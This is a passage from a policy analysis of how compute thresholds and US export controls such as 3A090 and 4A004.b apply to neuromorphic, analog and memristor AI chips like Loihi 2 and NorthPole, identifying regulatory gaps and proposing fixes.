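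As conventional training improves, developers need less compute to match a given model, so the model's capability-equivalent count falls each year unless the regulator keeps using the same reference models. Nobody can measure the count until training ends, either, which is too late for any duty that should apply during training.

### Who could game each count

The executed count would be the easiest for developers to lower, because they control the number of time steps and can train the network to fire less often. They could also pack several spikes into one graded spike, or quote the count for one time step, as the keyword example shows. Sparser networks usually perform worse, which limits how far developers can reduce firing. The sparsest Loihi 2 language model from Richter and colleagues, for example, lost about two percentage points of accuracy. A developer just above a threshold might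 well accept that loss to avoid regulation.

A developer could lower a model's capability-equivalent count by making the model perform badly on the official tests, or by arguing for tests on which it is weak. But companies also want to advertise strong results, so a large gap between a model's advertised results and its official score would give a regulator reason to investigate.

The dense-equivalent count is harder to manipulate because reducing it generally means using a smaller model or less training data. Heim similarly points out that cutting conventional training compute usually makes a model less capable and therefore less risky. Regulators could check the network's shape against the developer's files. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) notes that providers already have to keep records of how they estimated their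 compute.

A developer could still exploit the definition of "shape". Suppose a network keeps only a tenth of its connections active at any moment but changes which ones are active during training. It could train all 2 × 10^11 parameters over the whole run, while a count of active connections at any one time would give only 2 × 10^10. The rule would have to count every connection used at any point in training.

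Chip makers have the opposite incentive, because a dense-equivalent figure makes their hardware look faster. A regulator who used Hala Point's headline speed in a hardware-based estimate could greatly overstate the work done. Strict dense counting could also be unfair to developers whose networks are sparse. For a network like the one Intel tested, the dense-equivalent count is about 100 times the executed count, so a developer could cross the EU threshold after performing only 10^23 operations.

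## Whether export control lists already cover neuromorphic chips

Unlike compute thresholds, export controls rate a chip by its maximum speed, so officials do not need to know how many operations a training run performed. The main US entry for AI chips, 3A090, names neural processors and in-memory processors among the chips it covers, but Loihi 2 and NorthPole both fall below its limits. A much older entry covers "neural computers" at any speed, and it may cover Loihi 2 because the chip can learn.

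Both entries are on the Commerce Control List, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains. Much of the list implements the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS wrote 3A090 outside the arrangement, to restrict China's access to AI chips.

### How 3A090 rates a chip

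The text of 3A090 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, applies to integrated circuits with one or more "digital processing units". It rates them by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulates the chip can perform per second, in trillions. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers the chip multiplies. A chip that performs 300 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 300 × 8 = 4,800, and so does one that performs 150 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the exporter must use the one that gives the highest TPP. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000.

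Performance density is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Only area with non-planar transistors counts, which leaves a gap for chips made in older factories. The density limits make it harder to avoid the controls by selling several small, fast chips instead of one large one.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
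| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Exporters normally classify their own chips, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tightened the checks that chip factories must make.

The first version of 3A090, from October 2022, also required that a chip be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, according to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Nvidia responded by selling China the A800, a version of its A100 with a slower connection. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* dropped this condition and added performance density as a criterion. Dropping the bandwidth condition made the entry more relevant to neuromorphic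 hardware, because a chip that sends only sparse messages has less need for fast connections.

The published control list is a better guide to which chips the US considers sensitive than to which exports need a license today. As written, the regulations require a license to export a 3A090.a chip to any destination. That requirement comes from a January 2025 rule in which the Bureau of Industry and Security set out to regulate the "global diffusion" of advanced AI models and large chip clusters. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, but the wording remains in the regulations.

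3A090 excludes any chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker did not design or market it for data centers. Many neuromorphic chips are meant for robots, sensors and other small devices, so this exclusion could become important if those chips got much faster. If a buyer put 10,000 robot chips with a TPP of 4,700 each in a data center, their combined rated performance would equal that of about 2,900 H100s. 3A090 would not stop the sale, though BIS's separate rules on particular buyers and uses might.

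### Whether a spike counts as a multiply-accumulate

In the regulation, a multiply-accumulate is D = A × B + C. On a chip with binary spikes, A is 0 or 1, so D is C or B + C, and the chip needs no multiplier to compute it.

A manufacturer could argue that such a chip has a TPP of zero because it never multiplies. This argument looks weak, because 3A090 refers to a "multiply-accumulate computation" and the chip produces exactly the result of that computation, whatever circuits it uses. The mention of neural processors adds only limited support, because in the chip industry the term usually means a conventional AI accelerator with multipliers, such as the ones in phones.

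If a spike does count, the bit length for an 8-bit weight is 8, even though the spike carries only one bit, because the formula uses the longer input. Unlike the EU AI Act, 3A090 counts integer arithmetic, and one of its examples uses 8-bit integer operations.

BIS has drawn this line differently in entry 3E002, which covers technology for designing processor cores. That entry has long counted multiply-accumulates. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) raised one of its limits from four to eight 16-bit fixed-point results per clock cycle. The bureau's *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021) then defined "fixed-point" for that entry to exclude integer-only formats. A spiking core that uses only integers would therefore not count towards that limit, although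 it could count towards TPP.

Sparsity creates a bigger problem than multiplication does. For a chip that can process both sparse and dense matrices, 3A090 uses the dense rate. This makes sense for GPUs, whose makers often advertise a doubled speed that applies only when half the weights are zero. But a spiking chip can gain far more than a factor of two by skipping zeros, and TPP does not count that gain.

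A spiking chip with a dense TPP of 1,500 would fall below every limit in 3A090. If it ran networks that let it skip 25 of every 26 operations, it would do the work of a dense chip with a TPP of 39,000, or more than two H100s, but 3A090 would still not require a license to export it. TPP would understate the chip's usefulness this much only if the sparse networks performed as well as dense ones, which nobody has shown for large language models.

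TPP can also overstate how useful a spiking chip is. A spiking network with 20 time steps may process each connection 20 times to do what a conventional network does in one pass. For such a network, a spiking chip with a TPP of 4,800 would be about as useful as a conventional chip with a TPP of 240, unless the spiking chip could skip most of those operations.

### Loihi 2 and Hala Point

Intel reports that Hala Point performs 20 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 17.4 trillion for each of its 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. If Intel followed the usual convention of counting a multiply-accumulate as two operations, each chip has a TPP of 17.4 × 8, or about 139. That is less than 3% of the 4,800 limit and less than a tenth of 1,600, the lowest TPP that 3A090 covers. Loihi 2's graded spikes can carry longer numbers, but even at 24 bits, the length of a full spike message, the TPP would be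 about 417.

Under the dense-matrix rule, the correct figure is probably much lower, because the headline rate appears to include skipped operations. Hala Point's rate of 380 trillion synapses per second comes to 0.33 trillion multiply-accumulates per second per chip, for a TPP of about 5. An official could still argue for the higher figure, because 3A090 also assumes a chip is as fast as its maker's highest published claim, but the choice makes no difference for Loihi 2.

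The choice between the headline figure and the dense rate could matter for a larger chip of the same design. Loihi 2 measures only 31 square millimeters, so the headline figure gives it a performance density of 4.5, which is high enough for 3A090.b. A chip of about 360 square millimeters with the same density would also reach the minimum TPP of 1,600, and 3A090.b would then cover it if its maker marketed it for data centers. At the dense rate, the density is only 0.17, and the chip would need about 9,400 square millimeters to reach 1,600, compared with 814 for an H100.

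3A090 rates each chip separately, however many a machine contains. Hala Point has a combined TPP of 160,000 by the headline figure, as much as ten H100s, but none of its Loihi 2 chips reaches the limits. Several related entries cover computers, but only those containing a chip that reaches the 3A090 limits, so they would not cover Hala Point either. By the dense rate, the whole machine scores about 6,100, less than half an H100, so Loihi 2 is too slow for this gap in the controls to matter much.

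### NorthPole

NorthPole comes much closer to the limits. According to DeBole and colleagues, 288 cards with one chip each can perform 60 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, or 208 trillion per chip. That gives a TPP of about 1,667. Their figures for 4-bit and 2-bit operations both give about 1,597. The exporter has to use the highest value, so NorthPole just passes the 1,600 mark.

IBM's NorthPole still falls outside 3A090 because its large area lowers its performance density. IBM gives the area as 800 square millimeters, which makes the density about 2.1, and a chip with this total processing performance needs a density of at least 3.2 to be covered. If NorthPole did meet the limits, the data-center exclusion would probably not exempt it, because DeBole and colleagues describe it as part of a server rack.

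A modest improvement would bring NorthPole under the controls. If IBM made it 44% faster at the same size, its TPP would reach 2,400 and its performance density 3.0, and 3A090.b would apply. A newer manufacturing process could have the same effect by shrinking the chip. At its current performance, NorthPole would fall under 3A090.b at about 520 square millimeters and under 3A090.a at about 280. A NorthPole good enough to compete with current GPUs would almost certainly reach these thresholds, although Kashif and colleagues warn that export controls may miss neuromorphic hardware entirely.

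NorthPole does avoid 3A090.c, the part of the entry that controls high-bandwidth memory if it can transfer more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. NorthPole's on-chip memory provides about 16, but it is part of a processor, and 3A090.c covers memory products. A country that could not buy high-bandwidth memory would therefore have an extra reason to develop chips like NorthPole. However, it would need about 420 NorthPole chips to hold as much data as the 80 gigabytes of memory attached to one H100.

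### Analog chips

The word "digital" makes 3A090 harder to apply to analog in-memory computing. A crossbar with 256 wires each way performs 65,536 multiply-accumulates per reading. If it takes 10 million readings per second with 8-bit inputs, the TPP formula gives it a score of about 10.5. A chip with 500 such crossbars would score about 5,240, enough to put a digital chip above the main limit.

Suppose the chip also contains a small digital processor with a TPP of 50. 3A090 applies to circuits with "digital processing units having" a certain TPP, so the chip's maker could argue that only the digital processor counts and the chip's TPP is 50. But under the entry's technical note, a chip's TPP is the total for "all processing units on the integrated circuit". On that wording, the digital processor brings the chip within the entry and the crossbars count too, giving a total of about 5,290.

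A chip with no digital processor at all would fall outside 3A090 on either reading. The entry mentions in-memory processors, but some of these compute digitally, so the mention does not show that analog ones are covered. Analog systems usually need digital circuits for some operations, but a manufacturer could put those circuits on a separate chip. The converters at the edges of the crossbars would have to stay on the analog chip, and it is doubtful whether a converter is a "processing unit".

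Other entries cover fast converters. Under 3A002.h, the US controls electronic assemblies that turn analog signals into digital data and then output, store or process it. For 8-bit converters, the limit is 1.3 billion samples per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2016 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2017) added a similar control on single chips, 3A001.a.14.

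An analog AI chip fits this description well, but its designer could easily stay below the limit. The crossbar in the example produces 2.56 billion readings per second across its 256 output wires. A single converter handling all of them would be well over the limit. If two separate converters split the wires evenly, each would take 1.28 billion samples per second, which is just below the limit, and exporters do not add up the rates of converters that work independently. Designers often use many slower converters anyway.

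Older lists had a category for machines that combine analog and digital computing. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Computers*, part of its 1998 list, covers "hybrid computers" with at least 32 converter channels, a resolution of 14 bits plus a sign bit, and 200,000 conversions per second. The resolution requirement would exclude most AI crossbars, including those Wu and colleagues simulated with 9-bit output converters. Hong Kong, whose list largely follows Wassenaar's, deleted the corresponding entry in 2004. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Category 4—Computers* now covers hybrid computers only if they were designed to model certain rockets.

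The general performance limit for computers has also become less useful for controlling neuromorphic chips. In 1998 Wassenaar used a measure called composite theoretical performance, which covered both integer and floating-point arithmetic. For special logic processors that performed none of the listed operations, it multiplied results per second by the word length and divided by 64, so a billion 8-bit results per second counted as 125 million operations. The current measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits. Under Hong Kong's text, a processor without 64-bit arithmetic has a rate of zero, so NorthPole and Loihi 2's neuron cores would both score zero.

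### The entry for "neural computers"

Entry 4A004.b covers "neural computers" based on what they can do and sets no minimum speed. They were already on Wassenaar's 1998 list, and the EU, UK, US and Hong Kong lists include them today. The entry also covers components specially designed for these computers, so it could apply to a single chip.

The definition describes computing devices that mimic a neuron or a group of neurons. Their hardware must be able to change the weights and numbers of connections between many components "based on previous data". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018) moved this definition from the general glossary into the entry itself because no other entry used the term.

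Loihi 2 and BrainScaleS-2 appear to fit the definition, because both can learn on the chip. A manufacturer might object that the definition mentions the number of connections as well as their weights, but setting a weight to zero effectively removes a connection.

NorthPole probably doesn't qualify, because an operator loads weights trained on other hardware and the chip leaves them unchanged however much data it processes. The same applies to an analog chip that only runs trained models. But if someone built Wu and colleagues' hybrid training system, it would have a good chance of qualifying, because its arrays would change their conductances in response to training data.

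GPUs also change a network's weights based on previous data during training, but they do so through software, in ordinary memory. If that met the definition, every GPU would be a neural computer and the limits in 3A090 would be largely redundant. The definition probably refers to hardware in order to exclude general-purpose machines. That reading would also exclude SpiNNaker, which most engineers would call neuromorphic, because its ordinary processors simulate learning in software.

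| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Meets 3A090 limits? | "Neural computer"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16,000 | 20 | Yes | Probably not |
| NorthPole | 1,667 | 2.1 | No | Probably not |
| Loihi 2, headline rate | 139 | 4.5 | No | Probably |
| Loihi 2, dense rate | 5 | 0.17 | No | Probably |

If officials applied the definition literally, a cheap sensor that learned to recognize its owner's voice could need a license, while a rack of 288 NorthPole chips would not. The controls could also affect research, because related entries cover software and technology for developing neural computers. A company might need a license to share unpublished chip designs with a foreign partner.

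The lists give no examples of neural computers, and it is unclear from their wording alone how licensing officials treat today's chips. A manufacturer can ask BIS to classify a product, and a published classification for Loihi 2 would settle much of the uncertainty in the US. Until then, a company that wanted to avoid 4A004.b could sell chips with on-chip learning permanently disabled.

That option would be of little use after a Grade 3 breakthrough, when on-chip learning could be the main reason to buy a chip. 4A004.b as written would then cover the most important neuromorphic hardware, even if the chips were too slow to fall under 3A090. It would do little to control Grade 1 hardware, which only has to run trained models.

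Paragraph 3A001.a.9 of the US list, now empty and marked "reserved", may once have covered "neural network integrated circuits". It is unclear when or why the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) emptied it. BIS's summaries of seven updates to the list, from *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) to *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023), do not mention a removal, so any removal probably came before them. If governments did drop neural network chips, a manufacturer could argue that they no longer wanted to control this kind of hardware, although the argument is weaker because they kept the entry for neural computers.

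### Quantum computers as a precedent

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has already written an entry for another kind of computer that FLOP/s describes poorly. In September 2024 it added 4A906, which covers quantum computers. These store information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Coverage depends on both the number of working qubits and the error rate of a basic operation on two of them. The number of qubits alone would be a poor measure, because errors build up during a calculation and can make a large machine useless. The more qubits a machine has, the higher the error rate at which the entry still covers it.

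A rule for analog AI chips could similarly combine speed with accuracy by replacing the bit length in the TPP formula with the effective number of bits, which accounts for noise. An 8-bit crossbar with only 6 effective bits would then have a TPP a quarter lower. But someone would have to measure the noise, while the nominal bit length is on the data sheet. In the notes to 3A002.h, BIS avoided this difficulty by ruling out the use of effective bits to determine a converter's resolution.

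Simpler changes would close most of the gaps in 3A090. BIS could add a note that adding a weight when a spike arrives counts as a multiply-accumulate. Deleting the word "digital" would extend the rule to analog processors. It would cover few other analog chips, because they would still need a high TPP. To account for sparsity, BIS could also set a limit for a chip's speed on a standard sparse network, perhaps with the help of NeuroBench. That limit would have to be higher than the dense one, or it would also affect GPUs that skip zeros.

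Quantum computers are an imperfect precedent. They are large, expensive and few in number, and a powerful one could break widely used encryption, which gives governments a specific reason to worry about them. Neuromorphic chips are small and varied, and the existing ones pose no comparable threat. Strict controls now would mostly burden universities and makers of sensors. Since Loihi 2 has less than 1% of an H100's TPP, BIS can probably wait to impose them, as long as it can act quickly when a much faster chip appears.

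The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can move fairly quickly by itself, and it replaced the original limits in 3A090 after a year. Changes through Wassenaar need the agreement of all its members, which include Russia, and then each country has to put them into its own law. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2018 Plenary Decisions Implementation* (2020) took effect 21 months after the members agreed on the changes, although BIS had introduced controls on five emerging technologies from the same meeting within six months. The decisions of December 2021 took until March 2023 to reach the US list in full.

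The same updates show how quickly a speed limit can become outdated. BIS raised the limit on adjusted peak performance from 8 to 12.5 trillion weighted operations per second in 2016, to 29 in 2018 and to 70 in 2023, the last time because ordinary database servers were about to exceed the existing limit. A limit designed for today's neuromorphic chips would need similar revisions. BIS could act faster alone, but a US rule has much less effect on chips that foreign companies can design and make without American technology.

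## Manufacture on older process nodes and with memristors

Export limits on finished chips have little effect on a country that can make equivalent chips itself, so the United States also restricts the machines that advanced chip factories need. Those restrictions would matter much less if older factories could make neuromorphic chips good enough to replace GPUs. Older factories already make several neuromorphic chips, including two Chinese memristor chips that made headlines for beating Nvidia GPUs, though both do specialized tasks on a very small scale.

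### The lithography chokepoint

Factories print circuits by lithography. A machine projects light in the pattern of a mask onto a light-sensitive coating on a silicon wafer, and later steps etch the pattern into the material underneath. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. The best deep-ultraviolet machines use 193-nanometer light, while extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometer light. Only ASML makes EUV machines. A factory without them can print quite fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but this costs more and causes more defects.

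Chipmakers name each manufacturing generation, or process node, in nanometers. Newer nodes use a different transistor shape. TSMC's *Transistor Structure* explains that the company's logic chips had flat, or planar, transistors until 2014, when its 16-nanometer process introduced transistors with an upright fin. The fin gives better control of the current and allows a lower supply voltage.

US rules set the threshold at about the same point. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats a logic chip as "advanced-node" if it has non-planar transistors or is made on a node of 16/14 nanometers or less. BIS requires a license to send certain lithography, etching and deposition machines to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. It also has wider controls on goods bound for factories that make advanced-node chips. In 2025 it extended its controls to upgrades that let existing deep-ultraviolet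 machines print finer patterns.

BIS notes that only a few contract manufacturers, or foundries, can make the AI chips covered by 3A090.a. A later chip-export rule in the Federal Register (2026) includes conditions meant to stop exports from using too much of the world's advanced foundry capacity.

Memory chips have their own advanced-node limits, but only for flash memory and DRAM (the usual working memory of computers). Memristors have no category, so a factory that puts them on top of 40-nanometer transistors does not count as an advanced-node factory, however capable its chips are.

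### Which nodes neuromorphic chips use

Neuromorphic chips might escape this chokepoint because the ways they save energy don't depend on small transistors. They skip unnecessary work and keep data close to the circuits that process it, so a 28- or 65-nanometer production line might be good enough. New materials could also help. A University of Ottawa review covers devices that could act as artificial neurons, and the university describes the materials as often cheaper and highly scalable.

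| Chip | Process node | Transistors |
|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS-2 | 65 nm | Planar |
| Peking University matrix solver (2025) | 40 nm | Planar |
| Phase-change memristor chip (2026) | 40 nm | Planar |
| TrueNorth, IBM's spiking chip from 2014 | 28 nm | Planar |
| SpiNNaker2 | 22 nm | Planar |
| Loihi | 14 nm | Non-planar |
| NorthPole | 12 nm | Non-planar |
| Loihi 2 | Intel 4, with EUV | Non-planar |

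Most of these chips support the argument, but NorthPole and Loihi 2, which have the strongest language-model results, both count as advanced-node chips.

Loihi 2 is the clearest counterexample because Intel made it with EUV lithography. However, its design doesn't depend heavily on small transistors. WikiChip Fuse's *Intel Introduces 2nd Gen Neuromorphic Research Chip* reports that it has 2.3 billion transistors, only 200 million more than the first Loihi, on about half the area. TechInsights' *Loihi 2 Advances Spiking R&D* says that Intel concentrated on improving the architecture instead of adding many more transistors. Intel says it developed the chip quickly because EUV simplified the layout rules. A 14-nanometer version would probably have been possible, though larger and less efficient.

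Older nodes are a bigger disadvantage for digital chips that store a whole model. NorthPole is already very large, and its memory would take up much more space at 28 nanometers. Memristors could avoid this problem because one small device can store several bits.

### Peking University's matrix solver

Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips*, describe an analog circuit that solves equations of the form

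Ax = b,

where A is a known matrix, b is a known list of numbers and x is the unknown. Its memristors are made of tantalum oxide, and each stores one of eight conductance levels, or 3 bits.

The circuit first finds a rough answer in one step. A second set of memristors then multiplies that answer by a precise copy of A to find the error, and the first circuit uses the error to calculate a correction. Suppose the equation is 4x = 10 and the rough circuit multiplies by 0.2 instead of 0.25. Its first answer is 2, which leaves an error of 10 − 8 = 2. The correction is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the next answer is 2.4. Repeating the process gives 2.48, and the answers keep approaching 2.5 even though the rough circuit never becomes more accurate.

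The largest matrix in the experiments was 16 by 16. After ten rounds, the results had 24-bit precision, comparable to ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. In a test on wireless signals between a base station with 128 antennas and 8 user antennas, after three rounds the solver made no more errors than a digital processor.

*China's analogue AI chip could work 1,000 times faster than Nvidia GPU* (Peking University, 2025) says the chip could reach this speed "with future improvements". For matrices with 128 rows, Zuo and colleagues projected about 10 times the throughput and three to five times the energy efficiency of digital processors. The thousandfold figure is a best case that assumes larger arrays and faster circuits.

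The 1,000-fold speedup is also relative to a single H100 core. An H100 has nearly 17,000 such cores, so a solver 1,000 times as fast as one core would have about a seventeenth of the whole GPU's throughput. Comparing the solver with one core is reasonable, since the solver is small and a larger chip could hold many of them, but the headline suggests that one solver is faster than a complete GPU.

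Running a language model mostly involves multiplying matrices, not solving equations. Zuo and colleagues mention second-order training as a possible use in AI, because it solves such equations to choose better weight changes. For that, they would need to handle much larger matrices than they have so far.

### The chip "478 times faster" than an A100

*A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026) describes a chip from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It runs a neural network together with an equation for how a shape changes over time. The researchers used it to reconstruct the folded surface of the brain from medical scans.

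A phase-change memristor stores a value by switching a material between ordered and disordered states. In the disordered state, its conductance slowly drifts, which is normally a problem. The researchers made the drift predictable and used it to choose the size of each time step, which otherwise requires repeated digital calculations. Other memristors on the chip multiply matrices in the usual analog way.

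The chip was 50 to 478 times as fast as an Nvidia A100, a GPU from 2020, at reconstructing the brain's surface. These figures combine hardware measurements with simulation. *Turning a Flaw into Feature* (Maier, 2026) gives times of 1.8 to 21 seconds for the GPU and 3.8 to 426 milliseconds for the chip, depending on how much error the user allows. The shortest times differ by a factor of about 474 and the longest by about 49, so the largest speed-up seems to apply to the least accurate reconstruction. *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, 2026) reported the full range alongside a reconstruction time of "less than half a second", which fits only the slower, more accurate setting.

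The neural network was also tiny. According to Maier, its weight matrices had at most 128 rows and 128 columns, or 16,384 weights each, which is far too few to use a GPU's full capacity. The result is impressive for brain imaging, but it provides almost no evidence about how a memristor chip would compare with a GPU on a large language model.

### How many wafers a frontier model would need

The amount of silicon needed to store a large model in memristors depends on a few assumptions:

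- The model has a trillion weights of 4 bits each.
- Each weight takes two memristors, so that it can be positive or negative. Maier describes this arrangement in the brain-imaging chip.
- Each memristor and its transistor cover 0.1 square micrometers at 40 nanometers.
- Memristors fill 10% of the chip, and converters and other circuits fill the rest.
- Working chips cover 80% of each 300-millimeter wafer, or about 56,500 square millimeters.

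The total area is then

10^12 × 2 × 0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 2 × 10^12 square micrometers,

or 2 million square millimeters, which is about 35 wafers. The table compares this with digital chips, using the same model and the same 80% assumption. The Loihi 2 figure is a best case in which weights fill all of its roughly 25 megabytes of memory, the amount given in AnandTech's *Intel Rolls Out New Loihi 2 Neuromorphic Chip*.

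| Hardware | Node | Chip area (million mm²) | Wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memristors | 40 nm | 2.0 | 35 |
| NorthPole | 12 nm | 2.1 | 37 |
| Loihi 2 | Intel 4 | 0.6 | 11 |

On these assumptions, memristors on a 40-nanometer process store about as much data per wafer as NorthPole does at 12 nanometers. This supports the claim that memristors can make up for an older factory, at least in storage.

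The least certain assumption is the share of the chip that converters fill. Zuo and colleagues found that converters dominate the area of their solver. Ulmann and colleagues think careful design can greatly reduce this overhead in high-precision solvers. If memristors filled half the chip, the model would need only 7 wafers. More precise devices would also reduce the number of wafers. USC Viterbi's *New Chip Design to Enable Arbitrarily High Precision with Analog Memories* (2024) reports that a chip from the start-up Tetramem stores 11 bits in each device.

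Existing research chips are much less dense. Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world's first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) gives the area of the brain-imaging chip's memristor arrays as 0.28 square millimeters. If the arrays hold at least one matrix of 128 by 128 weights, each memristor takes up at most 8.5 square micrometers, 85 times the assumed area. At that density, the model would need about 3,000 wafers if converters still filled 90% of the chip.

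Making even 3,000 wafers would not be much of an obstacle, because a large factory can process tens of thousands a month. Getting the chips to exchange data quickly would be harder, since two million square millimeters is 2,500 chips the size of NorthPole. Those chips would also hold only one copy of the model, for inference. Training with the common recipe of 16 bytes per weight would take 32 times as much memory, and the constant rewriting would wear out the memristors.

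### Yield and device variation

Chip makers also need nearly all of those memristors to work. Zuo and colleagues tested 400 cells and set every one to the correct level, but with a sample that small, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.75% (the upper 95% confidence limit). At that rate, a model with 2 trillion memristors would have 15 billion faulty ones. Neural networks can tolerate some wrong weights, and designers can add spare arrays, but both have limits.

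To deal with differences between devices, the researchers write a value, read it back and adjust it until it is close enough. This sets the conductance accurately but doesn't remove errors elsewhere in the circuit. In one experiment, the solver's rough answers were wrong by 19% on average, equivalent to a precision of 2.4 bits. Correcting them over three rounds took 288 low-precision multiplications for a four-by-four matrix.

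A language model can't use the same method efficiently. The solver can check a proposed answer by multiplying it by the matrix A, but there is no comparable shortcut for checking the result of a matrix multiplication. So either the chip has to split each weight across several devices, which takes more area and time, or the model has to tolerate the errors.

Large arrays cause further problems because solving an equation in one step requires switching on every row and column at once, which produces large currents and amplifies noise. Zuo and colleagues expect that solver arrays of 32 to 64 rows would already be useful, while arrays that only multiply can be larger. For phase-change chips, a commentary from *Science*, published in translation by the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), lists as open questions whether each cell can reliably store more levels, whether controlled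 drift stays stable over a wider range of temperatures, and how much drift error builds up in long use.

### The presumption for foundries

Older nodes also matter for export controls on the chips themselves. Since January 2025, foundries have had to presume that logic chips they make for other companies are data-center AI chips covered by 3A090.a if the chips have non-planar transistors or come from a node of 16/14 nanometers or below. BIS chose the node as a criterion because a foundry can verify it immediately, whereas a customer might lie about a chip's performance.

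There are three ways to overcome the presumption:

- An approved or authorized chip designer states that the chip's performance is below the limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed countries, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company confirms the transistor count.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the current eCFR text raises the transistor limit to 35 billion in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. It doesn't mention 2028, so the limit would apparently fall back to 30 billion that year.

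Existing neuromorphic chips could easily overcome the presumption. Intel and IBM are both approved designers. Intel's Loihi 2 has only 2.3 billion transistors, and IBM's NorthPole has 22 billion. The rules also let a foundry estimate an upper bound by multiplying the chip's area by the node's maximum transistor density. For Loihi 2, AnandTech's density estimate of 200 million transistors per square millimeter gives 6.2 billion, still far below the limit.

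Start-ups have less certainty. Until December 31, 2026, a designer headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries can count as authorized if it agrees to report information through its foundry. After that it must also have applied for approval, and its temporary status ends 180 days after it applies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved this deadline from April. A start-up with a small chip could still rely on the transistor count.

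A foundry doesn't have to presume that a planar chip from a node above 16/14 nanometers falls under 3A090, though the chip still can if it is fast enough. BrainScaleS-2, SpiNNaker2 and the two Chinese memristor chips are all in this group. Using the node as a warning sign makes sense for GPUs, but it could miss a powerful memristor chip.

### The gap for planar chips

The process node also affects performance density, because the calculation counts only chip area with non-planar transistors. An all-planar chip has no such area and therefore no performance density. 3A090 covers it only if its TPP reaches 4,800, because the lower TPP limits also require a minimum density.

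A planar chip with a TPP of 4,700 would therefore fall outside 3A090 even if its maker sold it for data centers. Three of them together would have almost the same TPP as an H100. If such a chip matched SpiNNaker2's measured 2.77 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, it would draw about 212 watts, which is practical for a data center.

This is difficult for digital neuromorphic chips because of their size. NorthPole has a TPP of only 1,667 and is already almost as large as a lithography machine can expose at once. A planar chip with a similar balance of memory and arithmetic would be even slower.

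The gap could be easier to exploit with analog chips. The 256-by-256 crossbar from the earlier TPP example has a TPP of about 10.5 if analog operations count. With the cell size and converter share assumed in the wafer estimate, 450 of these crossbars would fit on about 30 square millimeters and have a combined TPP of about 4,700. If planar area counted, the chip's performance density would be about 160, eight times that of an H100. Because planar area doesn't count, 3A090's density limits would not apply. No one has built such a chip, and noise could make it much less useful than its rating suggests.

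Adding a modern part can have the opposite effect. Suppose a company packages a planar analog chip with a TPP of 2,000 together with a 50-square-millimeter digital controller that has non-planar transistors. If officials treat the package as one integrated circuit, only the controller's area counts, so the performance density is at least 40, above the limit of 5.92. 3A090.a would then cover the package if its maker marketed it for data centers.

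BIS could close the gap by counting the area of every processing chip, whether or not its transistors are planar. Large, slow planar chips would still have a low performance density, so the change would mainly affect small, fast ones.

### Possible new chokepoints

If memristor chips became important, governments might look for new materials or machines to control. Materials look like a poor choice because a country that lost access to one could switch to a different type of device. *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* (2024) lists several competing types, including resistive, phase-change, magnetic and ferroelectric memory, and says that one can often replace another in analog matrix circuits.

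The quantities are also tiny. The brain-imaging chip uses a compound of germanium, antimony and tellurium. A layer 50 nanometers thick covering a 300-millimeter wafer would weigh about 0.02 grams. Even if the factory wasted 99% of the material, it would need only 2 grams per wafer. China is a leading producer of all three elements, so the United States would have little chance of cutting off its supply.

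Manufacturing equipment is a more plausible target for controls. The foundry that made Zuo and colleagues' chip placed the memristors between the fourth and fifth metal layers of an otherwise ordinary 40-nanometer design. Doing the same requires suitable deposition and etching equipment, but makers of ordinary embedded memory use similar machines. Strict controls would therefore disrupt a large civilian industry, and many older factories already have much of the equipment.

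The manufacturing recipe may be harder to obtain than the machines, because small changes in a layer's thickness or composition can alter how a memristor behaves. Controls on this knowledge could slow newcomers, but they would come too late to keep it from China. Researchers there already have access to working 40-nanometer processes for tantalum-oxide and phase-change memristors.

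## Electricity use as a sign of large AI training

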